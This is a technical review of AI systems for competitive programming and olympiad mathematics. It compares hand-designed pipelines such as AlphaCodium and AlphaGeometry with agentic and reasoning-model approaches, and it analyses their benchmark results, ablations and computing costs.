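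Ridnik and colleagues compared their results with published figures for AlphaCode, DeepMind's earlier system, which generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and submits ten. With 100,000 programs per problem, AlphaCode solved 24% of the validation set and 28% of the test set. AlphaCodium solved far more of the validation set and about the same share of the test set, with half as many submissions. AlphaCode used its own specially trained model, so the results partly reflect the difference between that model and GPT-4. Ridnik and colleagues estimate that AlphaCodium makes four orders of magnitude fewer model calls, but they count a million calls for AlphaCode's 100,000 programs. At one call per program, the difference is three orders of magnitude.

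The comparison with CodeChain, another system that has a model revise its own code, is cleaner because both used GPT-3.5. AlphaCodium scored 25% on the validation set and 17% on the test set, while CodeChain scored 17% and 14%.

Ridnik and colleagues compared the whole sequence with a single prompt and published no stage-by-stage ablation, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the order of the steps. Running the code, the generated tests, the anchors, and the twentyfold increase in model calls could each explain part of it.

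### What stronger models did to hand-written strategies

A year later, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared strategies written by people with ones a model had learned in training, using three systems. o1 is a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. o1-ioi is o1 trained further on programming and given a hand-written strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). o3 is a later model with no strategy written specially for contests.

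The IOI sets six problems worth 100 points each. Problems consist of subtasks that earn partial credit, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The strategy for o1-ioi went like this:

1. Write a separate version of the problem for each subtask, leaving out the information about the others.
2. Draw 10,000 programs from the model for each subtask.
3. Ask the model for programs that generate random test inputs, and for others that check whether an input is legal. Keep 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accept.
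4. Run every candidate on these inputs, and put candidates whose outputs all match into one cluster.
5. Score the candidates with a learned scoring function, marking them down for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. A cluster's score is the average of its members' scores, less a penalty for each submission already made from it.
6. Submit the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest.

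Clustering avoids the problem that test anchors were meant to solve. It compares the programs with one another, so the model has to produce legal inputs but no expected outputs. The strategy also does no repair between submissions, and relies instead on generating many programs and choosing well among them. People still did much of the design, and El-Kishky and colleagues tuned the scoring weights by simulating submissions to earlier olympiads.

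The systems were tested in simulated Codeforces contests and on the six problems of IOI 2024. Codeforces ratings resemble chess ratings, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one of placing higher.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, no strategy | 1807 | 156 (random choice of 50) |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | not reported |
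| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The hand-written strategy added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating. The simplest part, running each program on the public tests and rejecting the failures, added 285 of them, and the generated inputs, clusters and scoring added the other 122. This is the closest available substitute for AlphaCodium's missing ablation. It suggests that much of the value of such systems may come from running the code at all, but the evidence is limited because o1-ioi's strategy selects programs, whereas AlphaCodium repairs them.

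At the IOI, the hard part was choosing which programs to submit. When El-Kishky and colleagues raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection strategy, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, so the model had generated good programs. With 50 submissions, the selection strategy recovered only 57 of the 206 points between random choice and that score.

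Although o3 had no such strategy, it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. El-Kishky and colleagues gave it the whole problem statement and let it divide up the work itself. Within one attempt, o3 writes a program, runs it on the public tests and revises it. When a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second, slow program that tries every possibility, then compares the two programs' outputs on small random inputs. This resembles AlphaCodium's stages 5 to 8, but the expected outputs are more reliable, because the slow program is much less likely to get a small case wrong than a model working it out in words.

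The comparison is heavily confounded because o3 was also a stronger model. It had far more reinforcement learning than o1, and the version tested on the IOI problems had newer training data. El-Kishky and colleagues did not run o3 with o1-ioi's strategy, so the results don't show whether the strategy would have improved o3. They do show that one further round of model development helped more than the strategy did, with o3 rated 510 points above o1-ioi using its full strategy.

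o3 still used a fixed procedure. For the Codeforces contests, El-Kishky and colleagues sampled 1,162 programs per problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and allowed ten submissions. On one hard problem only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, so ten random submissions would have included a correct one about 5% of the time. With the ranking, the first submission was correct. For the IOI they sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. By the time of o3, people had stopped writing the contest-specific parts, such as the split into subtasks and the clustering, but they still decided that the system should sample many programs, rank them and submit the best.

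### AlphaCodium with a reasoning model inside

CodiumAI, now called Qodo, ran its own test after OpenAI released the first o1 models. In *Unleashing System 2 Thinking?*, the company reports that AlphaCodium raised the pass@5 of o1-mini and o1-preview on CodeContests well above direct prompting, and also claims better results than o1-ioi.

The first claim is plausible. El-Kishky and colleagues mention that OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code, so AlphaCodium gave it something it lacked, whereas o3 could already write, run and revise a program within a single attempt. The claim about o1-ioi is much weaker because Qodo measured pass@5 on CodeContests, while OpenAI's headline figures for o1-ioi are ratings from simulated contests and an IOI score. Qodo also had an interest in the outcome, since AlphaCodium is its own system.

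### Programming contests in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's results improved quickly after o1-ioi finished in the 49th percentile at IOI 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), an OpenAI system placed ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants at IOI 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit at the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the remaining one on its ninth submission. OpenAI said it had not trained these systems specifically for the contests.

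The interpreter still had a role. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky as confirming that the models could compile and test their programs during the ICPC run, though they had no internet access.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds annual finals with a heuristic division, where contestants seek the best possible score on an open-ended problem, and an algorithm division, where they must find exact solutions. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the heuristic final. Sakana AI later won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, against 804 human participants, with an agent that uses models from several companies. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won both divisions of the finals in July 2026.

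In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, worth 8,300 points in total according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026). The best human scored 4,300. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model with a small harness (the code around the model) for applying more computation during the contest. The system needed the extra computation. The Decoder reports that it usually finished earlier contests in under an hour, but this time it took about three hours to solve the fourth problem and longer to solve the fifth.

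Researchers outside OpenAI still design elaborate fixed procedures, and these still raise scores. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a sequence much like o1-ioi's. They generated many solutions, clustered and ranked them, and submitted them in rotation. With this procedure, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached a gold-medal score on IOI 2025.

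The same NVIDIA group then added repair in a loop called GenCorrect. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop and cites AlphaCodium among its sources. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, the system picks ten that differ as much as possible, and the contest's judge scores them on each subtask. The system then adds the scores and three of the earlier programs to the prompt for the next round. Because the feedback comes from the contest's judge, the system doesn't need generated expected outputs or anchors.

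On IOI 2025, where the gold threshold was 438.3, GenCorrect raised the score of Ultra-CC, the larger of the group's two models, from 343.9 after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth. The smaller model, Nano-CC, rose from 360.6 to 468.2. Part of this increase comes from having 50 submissions instead of ten. When Ficek and colleagues had the judge mark 200 independent programs from each model and counted the best result on each subtask, Ultra-CC scored 505 and Nano-CC scored 461. With selection and feedback, GenCorrect therefore did about as well with 50 submissions as independent sampling did with 200, although it generated up to 1,000 programs to do so. On the ICPC problems, where the judge returns only pass or fail, both models gained less than one solved problem out of 12 and levelled off after two or three rounds.

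GenCorrect's prompt contains all the subtasks, and the model chooses which to work on, a decision that o1-ioi's designers made themselves. Ficek and colleagues say that this approach greatly reduces the number of programs needed per problem. They also included examples of a model improving an earlier solution in the training data, so their models were trained on the kind of revision used in the loop.

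Ultra-CC ran live during IOI 2026 under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants, using up to 760 GPUs. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. For this run, its last round was extended to 1,000 programs, and it chose among them using generated test inputs and a scoring script, much as o1-ioi did. Afterwards, the ordinary five-round loop was run five times on the same problems and averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score is well within that range, so a single run cannot show that the extra hand-designed stage added anything.

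## What does strict turn-taking cost on the problems it was built for?

In AlphaGeometry and its successors, the language model and the symbolic engine take turns by a fixed rule. Olympiad geometry suits this loop better than any other subject, so it is the best place to look for losses caused by the loop itself. The loop has four rigidity costs, meaning accuracy, coverage or computing time that a system loses because the rule can't adapt to the problem.

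### What the loop cannot do

The model can only add to the figure. The loop has no step for checking a particular fact, such as whether four given points lie on a circle, even when knowing it would help.

Nor can the model set an intermediate goal. The geometry problem from IMO 2024 shows what this rules out. In a triangle ABC, I is the centre of the inscribed circle, K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB, and the problem defines three more points, P, X and Y. The task is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°. One system that solved it is TongGeometry, which Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, built on the same plan as AlphaGeometry. Its proof goes through two equalities:

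```
∠AIK = ∠PYX     and     ∠AIL = ∠PXY
```

Adding the two equalities gives ∠KIL = ∠PYX + ∠PXY, and the goal follows because the angles of triangle PXY sum to 180°. AlphaGeometry2's proof uses the same split. A person who saw this split could search more narrowly, for a point that helps with ∠AIK = ∠PYX alone, but neither system's model can write down such a target. TongGeometry's model extended AI beyond I by its own length, AlphaGeometry2's added a point E on line BI with ∠AEB = 90°, and each engine found the equalities among everything else it derived.

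Asking an engine to prove an intermediate goal adds nothing if the engine computes the whole deduction closure, because it has already derived every statement its rules allow. Such a goal can still help the model choose the next point, and it can let an engine skip parts of the closure that don't matter.

The loop also runs the engine on a fixed schedule. AlphaGeometry runs it after every new point, so if a proof needs four new points together, the first three runs are wasted. Worse, the beam search may drop the right figure before the fourth point is added, because its ranking doesn't use the engine's results. Zhang and colleagues report that TongGeometry fails on problems that need several related points. They suspect the training data, in which examples become exponentially rarer as the chain of constructions gets longer, so turn-taking may not be the main cause.

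Finally, little information from a failed attempt carries over to the next. AlphaGeometry's model receives none of the facts that the engine derived, and AlphaGeometry2's analysis string only partly fixes this. The model in ByteDance's Seed-Geometry, described in *Seed-Prover* (2025), doesn't even receive the statement to prove, because the team found training and solving more manageable without it.

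Some of these drawbacks can be remedied without changing the turn order. *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) describes a system in which a solver that fails gives a small model the known facts, the unresolved subgoals, the theorems it could not match and a short diagnosis. The model then proposes lemmas in a form the verifier can read. Because the model acts only after the solver has failed, the order is as strict as AlphaGeometry's, and only the information passed and the kinds of move differ.

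### A model that chooses its moves

In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) drop the fixed turn-taking rule and use an agent called InternGeometry. On the first turn, the model sets up the problem in the engine. On each later turn, it reasons in natural language and then either adds a construction or proposes a statement for the engine to prove. An attempt ends with a proof or after 200 turns.

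Let *X* be the problem, *G* the model and *H* the history. On turn *t*, the model writes some reasoning *T* and an action *A*, and the engine, whose state is *E*, returns a result *O*:

```
(T_t, A_t) = G(X, W(H_{t−1}))
(O_t, E_t) = E_{t−1}(A_t)
H_t        = H_{t−1} + (T_t, A_t, O_t)
```

The first line is the model's turn. *W* is a memory manager that shortens the history before the model reads it, keeping the main actions and whether each one worked, along with the latest result in full. In the second line the engine carries out the action and updates its state, which holds the figure and every statement proved so far. The third line appends the turn to the history. In the same notation, AlphaGeometry's model computes:

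```
A_t = G(X, A_1, …, A_{t−1})
```

The results *O* are missing from its input, and *A* can only be a construction.

InternGeometry still has some hand-written control. Long runs tend to collapse into repetition, so a rule-based check discards a turn and samples again if the turn repeats an earlier action, rambles without stopping or contains no valid action. The check also rejects a turn if the model has used the same type of action too many times in a row, so the model cannot keep adding points indefinitely.

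The model first imitates worked attempts at 7,000 problems, then practises on about 6,000 synthetic problems by reinforcement learning. Each turn gets a reward of 1 or 0, and it gets 1 only if the attempt ends in a proof and the turn was useful. A proposed statement counts as useful if the engine proved it, and a construction counts as useful if the final proof uses it.

The difficulty of the practice problems, which Zhao and colleagues measure by the number of steps in the engine's proof, follows the model's progress. If the average reward in a round exceeds one half, the next round is harder, and otherwise it is easier. The reason for choosing one half is that learning depends on how far a reward departs from the average. For a reward that equals 1 with probability *p*, the expected departure, in units of the standard deviation, is

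```
p · (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p))  +  (1 − p) · p/√(p(1 − p))  =  2√(p(1 − p))
```

This is largest, at 1, when *p* = 1/2. When the model succeeds only 5% of the time, it falls to 0.44.

The schedule made a large difference. After imitation alone, the model solved 22 of the 50 IMO problems from 2000 to 2024. Further training raised this to 24 with only hard problems, 29 with only easy ones, 38 with the same mixture of problems as the schedule but in random order, and 44 with the schedule itself.

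### Which freedoms mattered

That score of 44 compares with 42 for AlphaGeometry2, which used 300 million training examples, while Zhao and colleagues used 13,000. InternGeometry also solved the geometry problem from IMO 2025. The scores are pass@256, so a problem counts as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeds. Because the engine checks every proof, picking out the successful attempt takes no extra work.

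Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

| Version of InternGeometry | Solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 44 |
| No rejection of repeated and malformed turns | 38 |
| No proposed statements | 35 |
| No proposed statements and no slow thinking | 23 |
| No memory compression | 20 |

The drop from 44 to 35 is the most direct measurement so far of how much limiting an agent to one kind of move hurts its results in geometry. It may overstate the effect, because a model trained with two kinds of move and then denied one is likely to do worse than a model that only ever had one. AlphaGeometry2's single beam search of the original kind, which uses a specialist model, also allows only constructions. It solved 38, slightly more than the agent limited to constructions.

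Zhao and colleagues attribute an increase from 23 to 44 problems solved to slow thinking, the reasoning before each action. But the version that scored 23 also could not propose statements. It should be compared with the version that scored 35, so the reasoning let an agent that could only add points solve 12 more problems.

Memory compression mattered most. Without it, the agent keeps its complete history and does worse than the version with no reasoning and no proposals. Giving a planner the full history is therefore not enough, because hundreds of turns of raw results apparently do more harm than good. In a milder case, adding execution traces and failed solutions to AlphaCodium's repair prompt brought no improvement.

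The best evidence that the agent learns during an attempt comes from comparing many short attempts with fewer long ones at the same total number of turns. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the score rose slowly with extra turns when attempts were capped at 64 turns, and much faster when the cap was 200. If the model learned nothing from its failures, fresh starts should do about as well. But long attempts can also collect more points in the figure, which would help even a model that made no use of earlier results.

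### The engine changed too

InternGeometry solved all 42 problems that AlphaGeometry2 solved, plus the sixth problems of IMO 2018 and IMO 2023. Chervonyi and colleagues had attributed AlphaGeometry2's failures on those two problems to rules missing from its engine, including rules for the radical axis (the line of points that have equal power with respect to two circles, where power is a measure of a point's position relative to a circle).

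Zhao and colleagues extended an open-source engine called Newclid in three ways. Their version can adjust points already in the figure to meet several conditions at once. It accepts two names for one point, as AlphaGeometry2's engine does. It also adds theorems, including Menelaus' theorem and the power of a point, which is the basis of the radical axis. The two extra problems are thus the ones where a better engine would be expected to help.

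Both of these problems can be solved in a fixed order. Seed-Geometry solved them with an ordinary beam search, according to Zhao and colleagues' problem-by-problem table. It solved 43 of the 50 problems, including the first problem of IMO 2006, which InternGeometry missed, but it missed two that AlphaGeometry2 solved. Together, Seed-Geometry and AlphaGeometry2, which both use a fixed order, would have solved 45 problems, one more than InternGeometry.

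The 50 problems also leave little room to separate the best systems. InternGeometry fails only on the six problems that AlphaGeometry2 never attempted, which AlphaGeometry2's language can't express. Of the other 44, InternGeometry solves all and AlphaGeometry2 solves 42. A perfect score on those problems doesn't show how much harder a problem InternGeometry could solve.

### The test-time bill

Zhao and colleagues write that InternGeometry's test-time budget is "far lower" than AlphaGeometry2's. Their figures support this on one measure but contradict it on another.

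InternGeometry makes 256 attempts of up to 200 turns, so it calls its engine at most 51,200 times. Zhao and colleagues estimate 16,384 calls for AlphaGeometry2's best single search, which solved 38 problems, by multiplying a beam of 128 by 32 suggestions and four rounds. This is too high, because the beam starts with only one figure. The four rounds contain at most 32, 1,024, 4,096 and 4,096 suggestions, or 9,248 in total. InternGeometry may therefore call its engine more than five times as often as that search.

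The full AlphaGeometry2 system runs several searches at once. Counted the same way, its narrow, deep search comes to 17,440 engine calls and its wide, shallow one to 33,824. Adding the best single search brings the total to about 60,500, slightly more than InternGeometry's maximum. AlphaGeometry2 also uses other kinds of search and several language models, so InternGeometry very probably makes fewer engine calls than the full system. Zhao and colleagues add that each of InternGeometry's calls takes less computation, because the engine tries to prove one statement or add one point rather than solve the whole problem.

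Language-model computation is another matter:

- InternGeometry writes an average of 89,600 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt, so 256 attempts come to about 23 million tokens per problem.
- An AlphaGeometry2 suggestion is a short formal line. At a generous 50 tokens each, 9,248 suggestions come to about 460,000 tokens.
- InternGeometry's model has 32 billion parameters and AlphaGeometry2's has 3.3 billion, so each token costs roughly ten times as much to produce.

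This rough estimate, which leaves out the computation needed to read the input, puts InternGeometry's language-model computation at about 500 times that of one AlphaGeometry2 search. Chervonyi and colleagues describe five kinds of search and several models, which suggests dozens of searches rather than hundreds, so InternGeometry probably used more language-model computation than the whole AlphaGeometry2 ensemble. In their appendix, Zhao and colleagues accept that their longer reasoning and larger model increase computation, but argue that this isn't a drawback because it gives a new way to scale up. That is a reasonable argument for the design, though it doesn't reduce the computation required.

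The saving in training data is also smaller when measured in tokens instead of examples. InternGeometry trained on 1.91 billion tokens, against up to a trillion for AlphaGeometry2. That is 0.2% of the upper figure, which is still a large saving, but it is about 45 times the 0.004% that comes from counting examples. InternGeometry started from InternThinker-32B, a reasoning model whose own earlier training isn't counted in the 13,000 examples. The early AlphaGeometry2 model that solved 27 of the 50 problems after 250 training steps had used only about 200 million tokens, a tenth of InternGeometry's total.

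Small training sets aren't unique to agents either. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 synthetic problems and used it in a standard beam search. The system solved 22 of the 30 problems in the older set, while its engine alone solved 16. AlphaGeometry solved 21 when trained on 20 million problems and 25 when trained on its full 100 million. Like InternGeometry, *Euclid-Omni* started with a model that already had mathematical training, which is the most likely reason so few new examples were enough. Some geometry training was still necessary, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each solved only 17 when prompted to suggest points without further training.

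### Fixed loops that do as well

Several systems keep strict turns and score about as well as the agent, often with far less equipment:

| System | What chooses the constructions | Engine alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid-Omni | One model, beam search | 16 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| HAGeo | Rules of thumb, no language model | 15 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| TongGeometry | Two models, tree search | 18 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
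| AlphaGeometry2 | Several models, parallel searches | 16 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Seed-Geometry | One model, beam search | – | 43 of 50 |
| InternGeometry | An agent | – | 44 of 50 |

TongGeometry solved each of the 30 problems within 38 minutes on one consumer machine with 32 processor cores and a single graphics card. Part of this result comes from its training data. Zhang and colleagues used statistics from 196 real olympiad problems to guide a 30-day search on 10,368 processor cores, which found 6.7 billion theorems that need auxiliary constructions. AlphaGeometry's training data came from random figures.

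TongGeometry also eases one of the loop's drawbacks without giving the model any new moves. One language model proposes constructions, and another, the value model, estimates how many steps remain before a proof, so the search can favour figures that look close to a solution. TongGeometry solved 28 of the 30 problems without the value model and all 30 with it. The two additional problems were among the hardest, Problem 6 from IMO 2000 and Problem 6 from IMO 2008. On a second set of 225 olympiad problems, the value model raised the score from 177 to 183, while AlphaGeometry solved 102. This second comparison somewhat favours TongGeometry because the 225 problems come from the same pool that supplied the statistics, although none was in the training data. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2026), limits its claim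 of beating average top human competitors to "this specific dataset".

ByteDance's team tried a value model too but dropped it. *Seed-Prover* reports that with extensive search the model could hurt performance, because its estimates contained large errors. This is compatible with the gain Zhang and colleagues measured, since they used a single small machine, where dropping bad branches early helps more. The ByteDance team also tried having the language model write the whole sequence of constructions at once, but this did much worse than proposing one at a time with beam search, so splitting the work into turns has benefits as well as drawbacks.

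The same team's prover for other branches of mathematics relies on intermediate goals. On the hardest problems, it generates about 5,000 conjectures, tries to prove or disprove each, and keeps the proved ones as lemmas. For geometry, where the engine already derives every consequence its rules allow, the team kept the beam search.

HAGeo, a system by Duan and colleagues that has no language model, is the strongest evidence against the view that turn-taking requires a lot of computation. It adds points in six rounds before it runs the engine again, a fixed rule that saves engine runs without any planning. If an attempt fails, HAGeo restarts from the original figure without using anything from the failed attempt. It still solved the geometry problems of IMO 2024 and IMO 2025 within 20 seconds each, using only CPUs.

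### How much the order can explain

The order explains little or none of InternGeometry's lead in score. InternGeometry leads AlphaGeometry2 by two problems, but a fixed beam search with a different engine solved both, and InternGeometry leads that search by one. Running an ordinary beam search over InternGeometry's own engine would separate the effect of the order from that of the engine, but the published ablations don't include this test. The order may explain part of the saving in training data, since the agent can work out during an attempt some of what a specialist has to learn beforehand. Pre-training and the difficulty schedule also helped, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

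InternGeometry lost nine problems without proposed statements. The fixed systems have the same restriction but make up for it with fast engines and thousands of attempts, which take little compute on these problems. The main drawback of strict turn-taking in olympiad geometry is therefore extra computing time, and even that is uncertain because the agent uses so much compute for reasoning.

Strict turn-taking has more room to reduce accuracy on harder problems. On 39 hard problems from the IMO shortlists, Seed-Geometry solved 22. Of the 409 competition problems that Duan and colleagues collected, 65 have a difficulty rating of 5 or more out of 7, and HAGeo solved nine of these with 8,192 attempts each. Quadrupling the number of attempts with random points raised the total solved only from 204 to 218 of the 409. Zhao and colleagues tested InternGeometry only on IMO problems, so it is unknown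 whether an agent would do better on these harder problems.

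## Why do these pipelines not carry over to other kinds of problem?

Strict turn-taking costs little in olympiad geometry, but geometry also supplies everything else that AlphaGeometry's loop depends on. Trinh and colleagues argue that the method is general, because proofs in many branches of mathematics need some object that the problem doesn't mention, much as a geometry proof needs an extra point. They list four ingredients that a new domain must have before their way of generating training data will work there:

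1. A formal implementation of the domain's objects and definitions. For geometry, this is a small language with statements such as "these three points lie on one line".
2. A sampler of random premises. AlphaGeometry's sampler builds a figure one object at a time, defining each from earlier ones, so the premises never contradict one another.
3. A symbolic engine that works within the implementation and derives consequences from the premises.
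4. A traceback procedure for the engine, which finds the premises that a derived fact really needs.

Trinh and colleagues expected difficulty with all four ingredients. They called existing formalisations of combinatorics "very nascent", which makes the first two hard to supply, and noted that building a powerful engine and its traceback takes deep expertise in each domain.

### The part of geometry that the language leaves out

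Even within geometry, AlphaGeometry's formal language cannot express some problems. It has nine kinds of statement, such as "AB = CD" and "AB is perpendicular to CD". Chervonyi and colleagues raised its coverage of the IMO's geometry problems from 66% to 88% by adding linear equations between lengths or angles, problems that require finding the size of an angle or ratio, and locus problems. In a locus problem, part of the figure moves and the task is to show, for example, that a line always passes through one fixed point.

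The missing 12% consists of problems with three-dimensional figures, inequalities, non-linear equations, or *n* points, where *n* can be any whole number. A statement in this language names each of its points, so it cannot refer to *n* of them.

Widening the language also made figures harder to draw. The original system could place points one after another because at most two conditions defined each point. AlphaGeometry2 also accepts problems such as "let ABC be a triangle with incentre I such that IA = 2·IB". The angle bisectors already determine I, so the extra condition restricts the triangle itself, and there is no general method for placing the four points one at a time. So Chervonyi and colleagues wrote a numerical search that starts from rough positions and moves all the points together until every condition holds. It found figures for 43 of 44 problems within an hour.

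The remaining manual job is translation into the formal language, which Chervonyi and colleagues call a major weakness of systems like theirs. Formalising is harder than translating between human languages because it often means restating the problem in a different form. They had Gemini translate each problem five times and merge the results in a sixth call, which produced 33 correct translations out of 44. It made almost no mistakes on the easier problems. A fully automatic version could therefore have solved at most 33 of the full set of 50 problems, compared with the 42 that AlphaGeometry2 solved from hand translations.

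### Why combinatorics is harder still

Combinatorics deals with counting and arranging things, and its problems often define their own objects. One problem in the 2025 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, concerns orderings of the numbers 1 to *n*. A pattern *s* of *n* − 1 signs specifies whether each step in an ordering goes up or down, and *f*(*s*) is the number of orderings that fit the pattern. The task is to find the patterns with the largest *f*(*s*). When *n* = 3, "up, up" fits only 1, 2, 3, while "up, down" fits 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1.

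The AI company Axiom built AxiomProver, which writes proofs in Lean, a general-purpose formal language whose checker verifies every step. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) explains that its mathematicians and its system both hit on the same idea for this problem. They cut each ordering at its largest or smallest number and count the two pieces separately. Since every ordering has one largest and one smallest number, this counts everything twice:

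```
2·f(s) = sum over k of  f(signs left of the cut) · f(signs right of the cut) · C(n−1, k−1)
```

Here *k* runs over the positions where the largest or smallest number can appear, and C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to choose which numbers go to its left. For "up, down", the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so *f* = 2, as above. Axiom estimates that the whole argument takes a couple of paragraphs in English. The Lean version has 2,054 lines and took 518 minutes to generate.

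This problem shows why the four ingredients are hard to find. Lean can express the objects, but every corner case has to be spelled out. A sampler is harder to imagine, because no short list of random moves would obviously generate questions like this one. In geometry, by contrast, adding random points and lines almost always gives a legal figure with many theorems.

The engine is a bigger obstacle. AlphaGeometry's engine derives facts about the finite set of points in one figure, so it eventually runs out of new ones. The Putnam problem covers every *n*, and its proof needs induction, which derives the result for each *n* from the results for smaller ones. An engine that applied all its rules could keep deriving facts about *n* = 3, 4, 5, ... forever. Without a finished set of deductions, a sampler and traceback would be much less useful.

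AxiomProver doesn't use a special engine. It solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, eight of them within the exam time. The 12 included a two-player game and a plane geometry problem that Axiom's staff had thought it couldn't solve. A general language such as Lean therefore avoids much of the coverage problem, although the proofs can be very long. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), AxiomProver also removes the need for hand translation, since researchers give it a problem in ordinary language and it writes the Lean statement itself. This brings back the risk that the formal statement doesn't match the original.

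### Rebuilding the pipeline for inequalities

Inequalities look like a better candidate for transfer. Trinh and colleagues compare a geometry proof with an inequality proof line by line to argue that both fit their framework. But *Proving Olympiad Inequalities by Synergizing LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) later introduced an inequality prover, LIPS, that reuses little of AlphaGeometry.

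Their running example has three positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*² + *b*² + *c*² = 1. The task is to prove:

```
1/(a²+2) + 1/(b²+2) + 1/(c²+2)  ≤  1/(6ab+c²) + 1/(6bc+a²) + 1/(6ca+b²)
```

LIPS works backwards from this goal, replacing it with simpler goals until one is trivial. It has two kinds of step. A scaling step uses a known inequality, such as *u*² + *v*² ≥ 2*uv*, to replace part of the goal with something larger or smaller. A rewriting step puts the goal into an equivalent form.

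AlphaGeometry's engine derives only true facts, but a scaling step can turn a true goal into a false one. Suppose LIPS takes *u* = *a* and *v* = √2. Then *a*² + 2 ≥ 2√2·*a*, so the first fraction on the left becomes 1/(2√2·*a*), and the other two change similarly. When *a* = *b* = *c* = 1/√3, the new left side is about 1.84 but the right side is 9/7, about 1.29, so the new goal is false.

Both sides of the original inequality equal 9/7 at that point, so a scaling step that loosens the bound there at all makes the goal false. Li and colleagues counted 162 ways of applying *u*² + *v*² ≥ 2*uv* to this problem, and only six of them lead to a true goal. All six pair two of the variables, as in *u* = *a* and *v* = *b*, which makes the two sides of the applied inequality equal whenever *a* = *b*.

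LIPS uses symbolic solvers to find the bad steps. Their main method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, divides the space of possible values into finitely many regions in which none of the problem's polynomials changes sign, then checks the regions one by one. The work can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, which often makes the method too slow to prove a competition inequality. Finding a counterexample is much quicker, and most scaling steps have one. LIPS stores each counterexample and tries it on later candidates before calling the solvers again. If the solvers fail, it looks for a counterexample by numerical optimisation.

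With *u* = *a* and *v* = *b*, the term 6*ab* becomes 3*a*² + 3*b*². The next move is a rewriting step. Since the squares add up to 1, 3*a*² + 3*b*² + *c*² equals 3 − 2*c*², and the goal becomes:

```
1/(a²+2) + 1/(b²+2) + 1/(c²+2)  ≤  1/(3−2a²) + 1/(3−2b²) + 1/(3−2c²)
```

A program can't list all such rewritings because there are infinitely many, so LIPS prompts GPT-4o to suggest some. This is the step in LIPS most similar to proposing an auxiliary point.

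The goal now separates into one piece per variable, and the tangent-line trick, a standard method, can finish it. With *x* = *a*², the right-hand term minus the left-hand term is (3*x* − 1)/((3 − 2*x*)(*x* + 2)). The denominator falls as *x* rises from 0 to 1 and equals 49/9 at *x* = 1/3, so the fraction is at least (9/49)(3*x* − 1). The same bound holds for *b*² and *c*², and the three bounds sum to (9/49)(3 − 3) = 0.

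Each round produces many new goals, so LIPS also needs a way to choose among them. AlphaGeometry used its trained model's scores for this. LIPS first keeps the ten most promising goals according to a hand-written formula, which favours goals whose terms all have the same degree and goals that mix few variables in one term. GPT-4o then ranks the ten. On the 16 problems that LIPS solved in one test set, it needed 15.75 rounds on average, while with perfect choices it would have needed 7.25.

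The table shows what Li and colleagues had to replace:

| | AlphaGeometry | LIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and definitions | Small geometry language | Lean, with hand-written rules for translating problems |
| Sampler | Nearly a billion random figures | None |
| Symbolic engine | Derives every fact it can | 96 hand-written scaling tactics, and solvers that look for counterexamples |
| Traceback | Finds the premises a fact needs | None, since the chain of goals is already the proof |
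| Language model | Small, trained from scratch | GPT-4o with no further training |

They did not use a sampler, partly because existing generators of random inequalities produced problems that were too easy or that all had the same cyclic symmetry. The largest competition-level synthetic dataset had 191,000 examples, compared with AlphaGeometry's 100 million.

LIPS proved 76.3% of 161 competition-level inequalities, with a limit of 90 minutes each. The best purely symbolic baseline, a group of four solvers, settled 59.0% and gave verdicts without human-readable proofs. On the 20 problems that an earlier system, AIPS, also attempted, LIPS proved 16 and AIPS proved ten. AIPS used a model trained on synthetic inequalities, so leaving out the sampler evidently did not do much harm here.

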